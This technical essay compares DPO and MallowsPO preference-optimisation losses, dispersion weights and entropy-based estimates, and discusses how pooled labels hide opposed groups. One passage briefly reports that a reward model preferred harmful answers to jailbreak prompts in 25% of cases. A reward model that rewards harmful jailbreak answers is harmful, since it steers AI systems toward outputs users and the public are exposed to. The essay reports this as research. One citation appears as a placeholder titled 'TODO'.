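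Suppose the reference model is equally likely to answer "New York" and "Chicago", and 51% of people prefer New York. After full training at β = 0.5, and counting only those two answers, DPO's model would answer "New York" 52% of the time, and the MallowsPO-θ model would do so 88% of the time. The MallowsPO-θ model would also give the better answer 88% of the time on a prompt where 99% of people agreed.

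In the derivation of MallowsPO-θ, a completion's reward is its place in the ranking, so first place scores one unit higher than second however few people agree on which answer belongs there. If the dispersion index is correct, MallowsPO-θ recovers the number of places between two completions, and the size of the majority does not affect that number.

### Early training and late training

Early in training, the dispersion weight adds to the difference that DPO already makes between the agreed and contested prompts, but by the end it has removed that difference. With many labels per pair, the net push at the start is $c\,\beta\,(p - 0.5)$, because votes for the two completions partly cancel. Under DPO, this push is about 49 times as large on the agreed prompt as on the contested one. The dispersion weight multiplies that ratio by 114, to about 5,600.

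A contested pair may take many steps to reach its final value. If each pair's gap could move independently in small steps, a contested pair would approach that value at a speed proportional to $c^2$. At $c = 0.04$, getting halfway there would take roughly 600 times as many steps as with DPO. A training run of ordinary length might stop long before the weight's later effect appeared, and Chen and colleagues' description would then fairly summarize what happened to that prompt. For an agreed prompt, the reversal comes much sooner, at a $\beta\,\Delta h$ of about 0.5, because the large weight quickly brings σ close to its limit.

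These examples use the weights that the Mallows model would assign if φ were known. The weights estimated in practice average 1 over the dataset and stay much closer to 1. With a weight of 0.8 on the contested prompt and 1.2 on the agreed one, the first pushes would be 0.4β and 0.6β, and the final gaps would be 0.05 and 3.8, which is close to DPO for both prompts.

A real network also shares its parameters across prompts, so no pair moves independently. Votes on other questions about cities can therefore act like extra labels on the New York prompt, which makes the case of many labels less artificial than it looks. A prompt that produces strong early updates can also change the model's behaviour on other prompts before those prompts have had much effect of their own.

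### The same result written as a KL penalty

Chen and colleagues state a result of their own, Proposition 4, that points the same way as the fully fitted calculation. It rewrites MallowsPO-θ as an ordinary RLHF problem in which $c(x)$ changes one of the two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\,c(x)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

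Here $r^*$ is the Bradley-Terry reward, whose gaps determine the choice probabilities. A low-dispersion prompt has a large $c(x)$, so the penalty for leaving the reference model is heavy. On a contested prompt, the penalty nearly disappears. In the contested example above, the reward gap is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.04β, so the optimal $\Delta h$ is 1/β. In the agreed example, the gap is 4.6 and the penalty is 4.6β, so the optimal $\Delta h$ is again 1/β.

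This is consistent with the claim that agreed prompts get more weight, because that claim is about the size of the first steps and the proposition is about where the steps lead. When $c(x)$ is large, training on a prompt starts with larger steps but ends closer to where it began.

The proposition's second version is described as having "the reward weighted by c(x)", but the formula and the proof both multiply the reward by $c(x)^{-1}$. The formula is correct, since dividing the reward by $c(x)$ has the same effect on the solution as multiplying the penalty by $c(x)$.

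The paper opens by writing the reward as dispersion, $c(x)$, times a scaled reward. Dividing this product by $c(x)$ leaves only the scaled reward, so the model learns to maximise that, even though people's choices depend on the whole product.

A companion result applies the same weight to MallowsPO-φ. This appears to count the dispersion index twice, because $g_{\phi(x)}$ already contains it and the published loss has no separate $c(x)$.

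The MallowsPO paper also places both methods in a wider family, ΨPO, which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2024. A function Ψ converts the probability that one completion beats another into something for the model to maximise. The choice $\Psi(p) = \log(p/(1-p))$ gives DPO. MallowsPO needs a conversion that depends on the prompt, which no single Ψ provides, so the paper defines a generalised ΨPO that allows it. For MallowsPO-θ, this version keeps DPO's Ψ and multiplies it by $1/c(x)$. For the contested prompt, that factor is about 25, enough to turn 0.04 into 1.

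### What Bradley-Terry already covers

The logistic formula is Bradley-Terry with rescaled rewards, so multiplying a MallowsPO-θ model's log-ratio gaps by $c(x)$ gives gaps with which DPO predicts exactly the same choices. Therefore, no set of preference pairs could show that one model is right and the other wrong.

DPO has no way to separate the strength of agreement from the distance the model moves, but MallowsPO-θ does. Whether a developer should want this depends on the model's purpose. DPO's 52% for New York would suit a developer who wanted answers to reflect how people divide better than 88% would. A developer who wanted the model to favour the most popular answer, however narrow its lead, might prefer 88%.

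The exact Kendall formula remains an exception to this equivalence, but the sigmoid approximation removes it.

### Why preference pairs cannot supply the index

The equivalence creates a problem for learning φ(x) from the training data. Suppose 73% of people choose A over B. The formula predicts this if $c(x)$ is 1 and the scaled rewards differ by 1, but also if $c(x)$ is 2 and they differ by 0.5, or if $c(x)$ is 0.5 and they differ by 2. The labels determine only the product of $c(x)$ and the difference in scaled rewards. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more labels don't solve it, because they only make the estimate of the 73% more precise.

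In Mallows' model the problem doesn't arise in this form, because places in the ranking are whole numbers. If two items are known to be neighbours, the gap between them is 1, so the size of the majority determines φ. Training loses that information by letting $\beta\,\Delta h$ take any value. Even if a developer restored the whole numbers, nobody could say how many unseen completions lie between the two in a pair.

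Training $c(x)$ along with the model would not help either, because on a single prompt a larger weight with a smaller gap can give the same loss as a smaller weight with a larger gap. Across a dataset, the network's limited flexibility and finite training time would make some combinations more likely than others, but these would depend as much on the network as on the people who supplied the labels.

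Under the exact Kendall curve, a researcher could estimate φ separately from the gaps between completions if many people compared three completions of one prompt in all three pairings. This would give three majorities from which to solve for three unknowns, φ and two gaps. If the majorities for the two neighbouring pairs are both 67%, the majority for the outer pair is 76% at φ = 0.5. It rises to about 80% as φ approaches 1 and the gaps grow to keep the other two majorities at 67%. A large enough sample could distinguish these cases, provided that people's rankings followed the Kendall model. Ordinary preference data has only one label on one pair for each prompt, which is too little for this estimate.

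The index must therefore come from outside the pair. It could come from repeated human judgements or from a proxy. Chen and colleagues use the model's own uncertainty as the proxy. If the proxy is wrong, the preference labels can't correct it.

### The two roles of β

MallowsPO-θ can also be read as DPO with a per-prompt β equal to $c(x)\,\beta$, so recent work on β also applies to the dispersion weight. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that β both sets how sharply the implied choice probability responds to $\Delta h$ and multiplies the gradient, which changes how fast the model learns.

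The first job has its own identification problem, because preference data cannot separate the strength of the KL penalty, λ, from the amount of noise in annotators' choices, $s_a$. Kruzhilov writes $\beta = \lambda / s_a$, and the loss depends only on this ratio. In these terms, $c(x)$ gives each prompt its own noise level, and a contested prompt is one where choices are noisy relative to the differences in reward.

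To isolate the second role, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset. The runs used plain gradient descent and four values of β from 0.0005 to 0.01. At the first step, the size of the gradient divided by β was the same in all four runs to within about 2%, as the formula predicts.

In these runs, the model stayed close to where it started at the smallest β, although a smaller β is usually expected to let the model move further from the reference. The final KL divergence was highest at β = 0.002, at 0.83 per token (a word or piece of a word), and fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01.

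Kruzhilov explains the pattern with a stopping rule under which training on a pair effectively ends when its gradient falls below some threshold τ. The gradient starts at β/2, so training on a pair never begins if β is below 2τ. The final gap grows with β until β is about 4.6τ, then shrinks. At that peak, $\beta\,\Delta h$ is about 1.28, the same value at which raising the dispersion weight stops increasing the gradient.

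If the same rule applied to $c(x)\,\beta$, very contested prompts would fall in a dead zone, where the model would learn almost nothing from them. Kruzhilov's fitted τ was about 0.0006, so the zone ended near 0.0012. With β = 0.01, a prompt with a weight of 0.04 would fall inside it, because the product is 0.0004. The threshold depends on the model, the learning rate and the length of training, but at this β, practical weights near 1 would keep prompts well above it.

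Many developers use the Adam optimiser, which divides the update to each parameter by the recent size of that parameter's gradients. Kruzhilov shows that this largely cancels the effect of β on learning speed unless β is extremely small. Adam removes a factor that all the pairs share, but it wouldn't cancel differences in $c(x)$, because it uses the same divisor for every prompt in a batch. A pair with twice the weight still contributes more to the shared update.

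Kruzhilov also found that the DPO loss is a poor guide to what the model has learned, because its value depends only on the product of β and $\Delta h$. Two runs on another dataset, UltraFeedback, had nearly identical validation losses even though one model had moved about three times as far from the reference in KL divergence. By the same reasoning, the value of a MallowsPO-θ loss can't show whether its dispersion weights are right.

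The proposed remedy is to divide the loss by β. This leaves the best solution unchanged and removes β from the front of the gradient. A developer could do the same with the dispersion weight, using

$$-\frac{1}{c(x)}\log\sigma\big(c(x)\,\beta\,\Delta h\big).$$

Every pair would then start with a push of β/2, whatever its dispersion, and a pair with many labels would still end at the same gap if it could move independently. Because the divisor differs between prompts, this would change how the network trades one prompt off against another, whereas dividing by a common β does not. Still, training with both versions would help show whether any benefit of MallowsPO comes from the early weighting or from the change in the final gap. Chen and colleagues list how the index improves performance as an open question.

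### A weight outside the sigmoid

*Beyond Pairwise* puts the index in a different position, where it acts as an ordinary weight. Under its reverse-major-index model, Mallows-RMJ, a person choosing between two completions picks the better one with probability $1/(1+\phi)$, whether the two are neighbours in the central ranking or a hundred places apart.

The likelihood of a label therefore depends only on whether the model puts the two completions in the right order. It is $1/(1+\phi)$ if the model does and $\phi/(1+\phi)$ if it doesn't. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping the part that training can't change leaves a penalty of $-\log\phi(x)$ for each pair in the wrong order and none for a pair in the right order.

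A penalty that switches on and off gives gradient descent nothing to follow, because it is flat everywhere except at the switch. The authors therefore replace the step with a sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ, and obtain

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMJ}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\phi(x)\;\sigma\big(-\beta\,\Delta h\big)\Big].$$

Now the index multiplies the whole loss for a pair. Doubling $-\log\phi(x)$ doubles the push at every stage of training, with no threshold after which the effect reverses:

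| Loss | Size of the push | Final βΔh, 51% majority | Final βΔh, 99% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta h)$ | 0.04 | 4.6 |
| MallowsPO-θ | $c\,\beta\,\sigma(-c\,\beta\Delta h)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Pairwise Mallows-RMJ | $-\log\phi\;\beta\,\sigma(\beta\Delta h)\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta h)$ | no limit | no limit |

The last row shows the drawback of the smoothed loss. Nothing in this loss makes the final model reflect a close division of opinion. With many labels on a pair, any majority pushes the gap upwards without end, because a wider gap always reduces the penalty on the majority's votes by more than it increases the penalty on the minority's. The size of the majority affects only how fast the gap grows, so a 51% majority eventually has the same effect as a 99% majority. The dispersion weight can limit the effect of a contested prompt only by slowing that growth, or by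 letting other prompts outweigh it where they conflict.

Unlike DPO's, the Mallows-RMJ loss's gradient is largest when the model is undecided between the two completions and shrinks as the model comes to favour either one. If the model strongly favours the rejected completion, with $\beta\,\Delta h$ at −4, DPO's gradient is at 98% of its maximum, while that of Mallows-RMJ is at about 7% of its own. *Beyond Pairwise* suggests that relying on order instead of exact rewards makes the model robust to noisy feedback. The small gradient does limit the damage from a wrong label on a question the model has already learned, but it also slows the correction when the label is right and the model is wrong.

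## Why one number cannot separate indifference from opposed groups

All of these losses treat an even split the same way, whatever caused it. Suppose labellers compare two answers to the question about the best US city, and half choose "New York" while half choose "Boston". At least three populations could produce those labels. In one, nobody cares which city the model names, so each person picks at random. In another, half the people firmly prefer New York and half firmly prefer Boston. In a third, everyone would prefer New York if they thought about it, but the labellers click without reading. This third case gives an exactly even split only if no labeller reads the answers. If one in ten did, New York would get 55%.

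The pairwise data are identical in all three cases. Adding more labellers doesn't distinguish them, since any two people disagree half the time in each population. But a developer should respond to each case differently. If people are indifferent, either answer will do. If there are two camps, the model could ask what the user wants from a city, or describe both options. If the labellers were careless, the population has a preferred answer, and the developer needs better labels to find it.

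### What anonymous labels leave open

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) calculates exactly how much such labels leave undetermined. In its model, each person has a stable tendency on a given pair of answers, equal to their chance of preferring the first minus their chance of preferring the second. Three quantities describe the population: the average tendency $m$, the variance $v$ of tendencies between people, and the share $a$ of responses with no strict preference. The model assumes that people with no preference choose at random, with equal probability, when the interface forces a choice.

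Anonymous labels determine $m$ and nothing else. The other two can take any non-negative values that satisfy

$$a \le 1-|m|, \qquad v \le 1 - a - m^2.$$

For an even split, $m = 0$, and the data fit pure noise ($v = 0$, $a = 0$), two firm camps ($v = 1$, $a = 0$) and complete indifference ($v = 0$, $a = 1$) equally well. For a 99–1 split, $m = 0.98$, so $a$ can be at most 0.02 and $v$ at most about 0.04. The cause of disagreement is therefore most uncertain on contested prompts, which are also the prompts that a dispersion index weights least.

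Two changes to data collection would separate the three populations. The first is to ask the same person twice, because the chance that two different people disagree, minus the chance that one person gives two different answers, equals $v/2$. The second is to let people say they have no preference.

| | Indifferent | Two camps | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing New York | 50% | 50% | 50% |
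| Two people disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One person, asked twice, gives different answers | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Share with no preference, if allowed to say so | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last row may not hold for careless labellers, who may click "no preference" as thoughtlessly as any other option. Including a few comparisons with an obvious right answer would help identify them. Asking twice also fails if people remember and repeat their first answer, because the model assumes that, for any given person, the two answers are independent.

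Stable disagreement need not be about values either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes annotators who interpret "helpful" differently, as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each could answer consistently for months, so they would look like firmly opposed groups in a repeat test, but clearer instructions might remove the disagreement.

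Both changes are hard to apply to existing data. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a dataset of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user, and each user's votes may be about different pairs. *TODO* (2024) points out that the DPO loss cannot handle ties because its formula requires a winner and a loser. A developer who collects "no preference" answers therefore has to discard them or change the loss.

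### Two camps in the Mallows model

The Mallows model behind the dispersion index has one central ranking. If people split into two camps, each with its own central ranking, the model can represent the distance between the camps only as scatter around that single ranking.

A mixture of Mallows models gives each group its own central ranking $\mu_k$, its own dispersion $\phi_k$ and a weight $w_k$ for its share of the population:

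$$P(\mu) = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{\phi_k^{\,d(\mu,\mu_k)}}{Z_k}$$

Let A, B and C again be New York, Chicago and Boston. Half the population has the central ranking A, B, C and the other half has C, B, A. Both camps have φ = 0.1 under Kendall's distance. Averaging the two camps gives the third column:

| Ranking | First camp | Both camps together | Best single Mallows model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.819 | 0.410 | 0.167 |
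| A, C, B | 0.082 | 0.045 | 0.167 |
| B, A, C | 0.082 | 0.045 | 0.167 |
| B, C, A | 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.167 |
| C, A, B | 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.167 |
| C, B, A | 0.001 | 0.410 | 0.167 |

People are now evenly split on every pair of cities. The average distance from any proposed centre is therefore 1.5, the same as for random rankings, and the best-fitting single model has φ = 1 and a dispersion weight of 0. A model fitted to either camp alone would have a weight of 4.6. The single model describes a population with no preferences, even though nearly everyone has a firm one.

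The error is less obvious when the camps are uneven in size. If 70% of people belong to the New York camp, the best single model has the central ranking A, B, C and φ of about 0.55. Its dispersion weight is 1.2, close to the value of 1 that DPO implies, so the prompt looks ordinary. But the model predicts that 6% of people would rank the answers C, B, A, whereas about 25% do.

Statisticians know how to recover the groups from full rankings. *Learning Mixtures of Ranking Models* (2014) gave the first efficient algorithm proven to recover a mixture of two Mallows models. According to *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* (2018), nobody knew before then whether even infinitely many rankings would determine the two groups uniquely. The 2018 paper extended the 2014 result to any fixed number of groups.

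Finding the groups does not require full rankings. *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (2020) studies how to recover the groups from sets of pairwise comparisons. In the example above, two answers from each person, recorded together, are enough to reveal the groups. Among people who prefer New York to Chicago, 82% also prefer Chicago to Boston, compared with 33% if all rankings were equally common. This pattern is lost when each comparison comes from a different person.

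### Measures of disagreement

Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, compare three existing measures by the data each one requires.

The agreement index uses only pairwise comparisons. If $p$ is the share of people who prefer one answer in a pair to the other, the index is the average of $|2p-1|$ over all pairs. It is 1 when everyone agrees about every pair and 0 when people split evenly on every pair.

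Rank variance applies to a single answer. It is the variance of that answer's place across people's rankings.

Divisiveness also applies to a single answer. It is based on the Borda score, which is the average number of other answers that an answer beats. To find New York's divisiveness, a researcher separates the people who prefer New York to Chicago from those who prefer Chicago, computes New York's Borda score in each group, and takes the absolute difference between the two scores. The researcher then repeats this with Boston in place of Chicago and averages the two differences.

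The paper calculates all three for populations ranking 15 answers, which differ in where people place one particular answer:

| Where people place the answer | Agreement index | Rank variance | Divisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every place equally often | 0 | 18.7 | 5.3 |
| Half first, half last | 0 | 49 | 14 |
| 5% first, 95% last | 0.12 | 9.3 | 14 |
| 19% first, 19% last, the rest in the middle | 0 | 18.7 | 5.3 |

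The agreement index has the same value for the uniform population and the evenly split one, but rank variance and divisiveness both differ between them. When only 5% of people put the answer first, rank variance falls, while divisiveness stays at its maximum because it compares the two sides regardless of their size. Neither of these two measures separates the uniform population from the one in the last row, where most people place the answer in the middle and two small groups place it at opposite extremes.

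These measures are calculated for each answer separately, so they can also reveal a compromise. In the three-city example, New York and Boston each have a divisiveness of 1.82, compared with 1.33 for every city in a uniform population. Chicago's is only 0.36, because both camps usually rank it second. A developer who wants to give everybody one answer might reasonably choose Chicago, but a dispersion index for the whole prompt wouldn't identify it as the compromise.

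Rank variance and divisiveness require one more kind of data, the share of people who rank an answer first among three. Each person can identify their first choice in two comparisons, by choosing between two answers and then comparing the winner with the third. By the paper's formula, estimating these shares to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 960 people for three answers and about 230,000 for ten. These figures assume that nobody makes mistakes, so the method separates opposed groups from indifference but does not address careless labelling.

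Pairwise data can distinguish indifference from opposed groups if the researcher assumes enough about the population, but two common assumptions give opposite results here. One is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings. Under it, even splits on all three pairs imply that all six rankings are equally common, so the researcher finds indifference. The other is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the answers lie along a line and people like an answer less the further it lies from their favourite. If the cities lie in the order New York, Chicago, Boston, the same even splits imply that half the people rank them in that order and half in reverse, so the researcher finds polarisation.

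### What a reward model learns from pooled groups

Developers usually pool everyone's labels and train one reward model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the result of this pooling when there is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity, mood or instructions.

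A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled data provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders answers by how often they beat the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to appear. In the city example, when people are evenly divided, all three cities win half their comparisons, so the model gives them equal rewards. When the split is 70–30, the model ranks the cities in the larger group's order.

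Borda count ignores how much an answer matters to each person. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot has mostly high-income users, and most of them would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that this information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 point to everyone else. Including it is worth 1.2 points on average, but an answer that includes it loses 80% of comparisons with one that doesn't, so the reward model learns to rank it lower. No other algorithm can always avoid this, because the paper proves that even unlimited anonymous comparisons don't generally reveal which answer has the highest average value. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for populations with as few as two types of user.

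The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of rewards for each answer. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean $\hat m(y)$ and standard deviation $\hat s(y)$. The loss for a pair in which the labeller chose $y_w$ over $y_l$ is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat m(y_w)-\hat m(y_l)}{\sqrt{\hat s(y_w)^2+\hat s(y_l)^2}}\right),$$

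where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped function similar to σ. If every completion of a prompt had the same standard deviation, dividing by it would have much the same effect as multiplying by the dispersion weight. The method is more flexible because each completion has its own spread.

That flexibility helps only if the data contain suitable comparisons. When the three cities split evenly on every pair, equal means fit perfectly with any standard deviations. Adding Denver, which both camps place just below Chicago, provides suitable comparisons. Denver beats New York about half the time, because the Boston camp prefers Denver, but it rarely beats Chicago. No single set of Bradley-Terry rewards fits these results, because New York's reward would have to be about equal to both Chicago's and Denver's, while Chicago's would have to be well above Denver's. The model can fit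 them if New York has a large standard deviation.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's conversation dataset, in which labellers judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They hid which instruction applied to each comparison. Their measure, $r^2$, is the share of the variation in reward that the answers explain, so a low value indicates a lot of hidden context. With the bell-curve version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined.

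The predicted ranges also helped with jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to get round a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. A second version of the method, which predicts a probability for each of several reward levels, did so for 13% when the researchers scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

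This is good evidence that the method can detect a large, known conflict between two sets of instructions, but weaker evidence that it can detect conflict between groups of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues count random mistakes as hidden context, so a wide range could indicate careless labelling as easily as opposed camps. The model also draws the rewards of two answers independently, so it cannot represent that the people who like New York most like Boston least.

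### Less weight, or separate groups

The main argument for giving contested prompts less weight is that a model can memorise nearly arbitrary labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that reward models trained on noisy labels tend to memorise erroneous patterns. It argues that ambiguous prompts have noisier labels, and it flags 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset as noisy. But some of those labels may be correct, because the dataset mixes the helpfulness and harmlessness instructions.

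Ghafouri and colleagues add support from survey research, where people often answer questions they have no opinion on. They recommend excluding or down-weighting such answers. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. If a high dispersion index mostly identified answers given without an opinion, a low weight would be sensible.

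When people split into opposed camps, a low weight leaves everyone with the reference model's answer. Suppose that model answers "New York" nine times as often as "Boston". If φ is 1, the dispersion weight is 0 and training on this prompt changes nothing, so people in the Boston camp mostly receive the city they rank last. Plain DPO would also leave the odds at nine to one if it had many evenly divided labels. When there is only one label, the weight prevents DPO from fitting the camp that supplied it, but no single set of odds can suit both camps.

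Training a separate model on each camp's labels would suit both camps. In the Boston camp, 98% of people prefer Boston to New York, so a model fully trained on their labels with DPO at β = 0.5 would choose Boston over New York more than 99% of the time.

Modelling groups has drawbacks too. The developer needs to know or infer which group each labeller and each later user belongs to. If the labellers had no real preference, the model would learn to personalise its answers based on noise, which is why Ghafouri and colleagues want evidence of stable preferences first. Saravanan and colleagues add that even persistent disagreement may come from something a developer would want to remove, such as different readings of the instructions. The better policy depends on why people disagree, which the dispersion index does not measure.

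### A dispersion index for each user

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues suggest replacing φ(x) with φ(x, p), where p is some feature of a user or group, so that the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model could vary between people. They argue that this is more natural in MallowsPO than in DPO, but they leave it to future work.

If the dispersion index is the only parameter that depends on p, the extension cannot represent opposed groups, because everyone still shares one central ranking and φ(x, p) only sets how closely each person follows it. If New York is at the top of that ranking, a user is never more likely to prefer Boston, since even φ = 1, the highest permitted value, makes the two choices equally likely.

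The extension would suit groups that share a ranking but differ in how consistently they follow it. *Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-k rankings* (2020) shows that an algorithm can recover such groups efficiently if their dispersions differ enough. Suppose half the labellers are careful, with φ = 0.1, and half rank at random. A single model fitted to all of them has φ of about 0.46. An index that depended on the labeller could give the careful half a weight of 4.6 and the others a weight of 0, which would remove the random labels without discarding the prompt.

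To represent the New York and Boston camps, the central ranking must also depend on p. A developer could include p in the model's input so that the model learned different answers for different users. But DPO could use the same input and learn each camp's preferred city from that camp's labels, without a dispersion index.

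## Estimating dispersion from a model's own uncertainty

MallowsPO needs a dispersion weight for every prompt, and preference pairs cannot provide one. *Mallows-DPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the MallowsPO paper, mentions that a neural network could learn φ(x). It proposes calculating the weight from a language model's next-token probabilities instead, which takes less computation.

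### From people's choices to the next token

The method relies on Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly probability is spread over a set of options. For $n$ options with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is 0 when one option is certain and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when all $n$ options are equally likely. If a model gives each of four cities a probability of 25%, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. If it gives one city 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. Dividing by $\log n$ converts these values to 1 and 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1.

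The authors connect entropy with dispersion through the two extremes of the Mallows model. As φ approaches 0, everyone prefers the higher-ranked completion, so the authors expect the language model to put all its probability on a single next token. At φ = 1, people split evenly between any two completions, so the authors expect every next token to be equally likely. Entropy is lowest in the first case and highest in the second, and the authors also use it to estimate dispersion in between. They describe this link as qualitative and don't derive it.

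Entropy may be related to φ(x) because a language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. If writers recommend many different cities, the model should spread its probability over many cities. But φ(x) describes how people rank complete answers. Entropy, which describes how a model continues a text, would match it only if the model gave each answer a probability that reflected how many people favour it.

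The argument is also too simple for open-ended prompts. People may disagree completely about cool ocean activities, but none of them wants an answer made of random tokens. Grammar and meaning rule out nearly the whole vocabulary at each step, so a coherent model's next-token distribution is never close to uniform.

### How the estimate works

The estimate of $-\log\phi(x)$ is

$$-\phi^* \log\!\left(\frac{H}{\log n}\right).$$

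$\phi^*$ is a scaling constant, unrelated to the dispersion index of any prompt despite the symbol. Lower entropy gives a higher estimate, which means lower dispersion.

Here $H$ should be the entropy of the model's whole answer. In principle this is the sum of the entropies at each token, averaged over all the answers the model could write. Nobody can average over all of them, so Chen and colleagues use the two answers in the preference pair:

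$$H \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} u_i(y_w) + \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} u_i(y_l)\right)$$

$N$ is the number of tokens in the longer answer. After the $i$th token of an answer $y$, the model produces probabilities for the next token, and $u_i(y)$ is the entropy of those probabilities. The formula adds up these entropies for the preferred answer and for the rejected one, then takes the average of the two totals. The paper's own notation conditions each prediction only on the latest token, but a language model's prediction also depends on the prompt and all earlier tokens in the answer.

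A vocabulary of $k$ tokens gives $k^N$ possible sequences of length $N$, so $\log n = N \log k$. The ratio $H/\log n$ is therefore roughly the average entropy per token divided by its maximum, $\log k$.

The calculation takes very little extra compute because DPO already runs the reference model over both answers to find their probabilities, and the same output contains everything the entropy formula needs. The entropies can come from a pretrained model or from one that has also been fine-tuned on example answers. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao and colleagues take them from the reference model.

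### Setting the average to 1

The authors choose $\phi^*$ so that the estimates average 1 over the dataset, which saves them from tuning it. Suppose a dataset has three prompts with normalised entropies, $H/\log n$, of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4:

| Normalised entropy | −log(H / log n) | Weight after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The middle column averages 1.24, so $\phi^*$ is 1/1.24, or about 0.80. Multiplying the middle column by $\phi^*$ gives the last column. These numbers replace the dispersion weight $c(x)$ in the loss, and the scaling absorbs the factor of 2 in $c(x) = -2\log\phi(x)$.

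Scaling removes any information about the overall level of agreement. If people were almost evenly split on every prompt in a dataset, with φ = 0.98, the true dispersion weights would all be 0.04. Scaling would turn them all into 1, even if the proxy were perfect. The estimate can therefore be used only to compare the dispersion of prompts within a dataset.

A prompt's weight also depends on the rest of the dataset. The prompt above with a normalised entropy of 0.3 has a weight of 0.97. If the other two prompts had entropies of 0.5 and 0.6 instead, its weight would be 1.50, even if the model and people's opinions of the answers stayed the same.

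The formula that Zhao and colleagues print has no $\phi^*$. On the three prompts above, it would give weights that average 1.24, which has the same effect as scaling the weights to average 1 and raising β by 24%.

The estimates also vary much less than Mallows weights do. For example, a dataset might have two prompts and the model a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. If the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens at every step for one prompt, and among twenty for the other, the normalised entropies are 0.06 and 0.28, and the weights are 1.36 and 0.64. By comparison, the Mallows weights for a 99% majority and a 51% majority between neighbouring answers are 4.6 and 0.04.

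### The simulation

Chen and colleagues tested the estimate on artificial rankings drawn from a Mallows model with Kendall's distance, so they knew the true φ. They took the top item of each ranking as the winner and the bottom item as the loser. They averaged the entropies of the winners and the losers, put that average into the formula, and plotted the result against the true $-\log\phi$. They report that the two match.

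The exact relationship follows from the staged description of the Mallows model, in which each item is φ times as likely to come top as the item above it in the central ranking. The losers follow the same pattern from the other end, so their entropy is the same. The table gives the results for three values of φ, with each column scaled to average 1:

| φ | True −log φ | Estimate, 10 items | Estimate, 1,000 items |
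|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.23 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

With ten items, the estimate is close to the truth. With a thousand, it still ranks the three cases correctly but understates their differences. This happens because a longer list raises $\log n$ but adds little to the entropy, since people rarely choose items far down the ranking. The longer list therefore adds nearly the same amount to every $-\log(H/\log n)$, and scaling to an average of 1 then shrinks the differences.

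So the formula can recover the order of φ values from the entropy of people's choices, provided those choices follow a Mallows model. The simulated choices follow one by construction. The simulation has one central ranking, with no opposed camps or careless judges, and every pair contains the best and worst items from somebody's complete ranking.

The simulation also has no language model. It calculates entropy from the simulated judges' own choices, whereas in training the entropy comes from a model's predictions about tokens. If developers had the distribution of people's choices for each prompt, they could measure disagreement directly and wouldn't need a proxy. The simulation therefore doesn't test whether a model's uncertainty reflects disagreement among people, which the method depends on in practice.

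### Estimates for two datasets

The authors then computed the estimate for two real datasets to find out whether human preferences are dispersed. One was IMDB, a collection of film reviews, where the prompt is the opening of a review and the model has to continue it in a positive tone. The other was Anthropic HH, Anthropic's set of AI assistant conversations.

Almost all the IMDB estimates fell between 0.8 and 1.2. The authors conclude that preferences there are "not quite diverse", partly because the estimates are close to 1. The Anthropic HH estimates were skewed and had high variance, which they take as a sign that preferences in dialogue may be dispersed.

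Scaling makes the average 1 in every dataset, so values close to 1 are not evidence that people agree. A narrow range shows only that the prompts have similar entropy. The distribution could look the same even if people disagreed strongly about every IMDB continuation.

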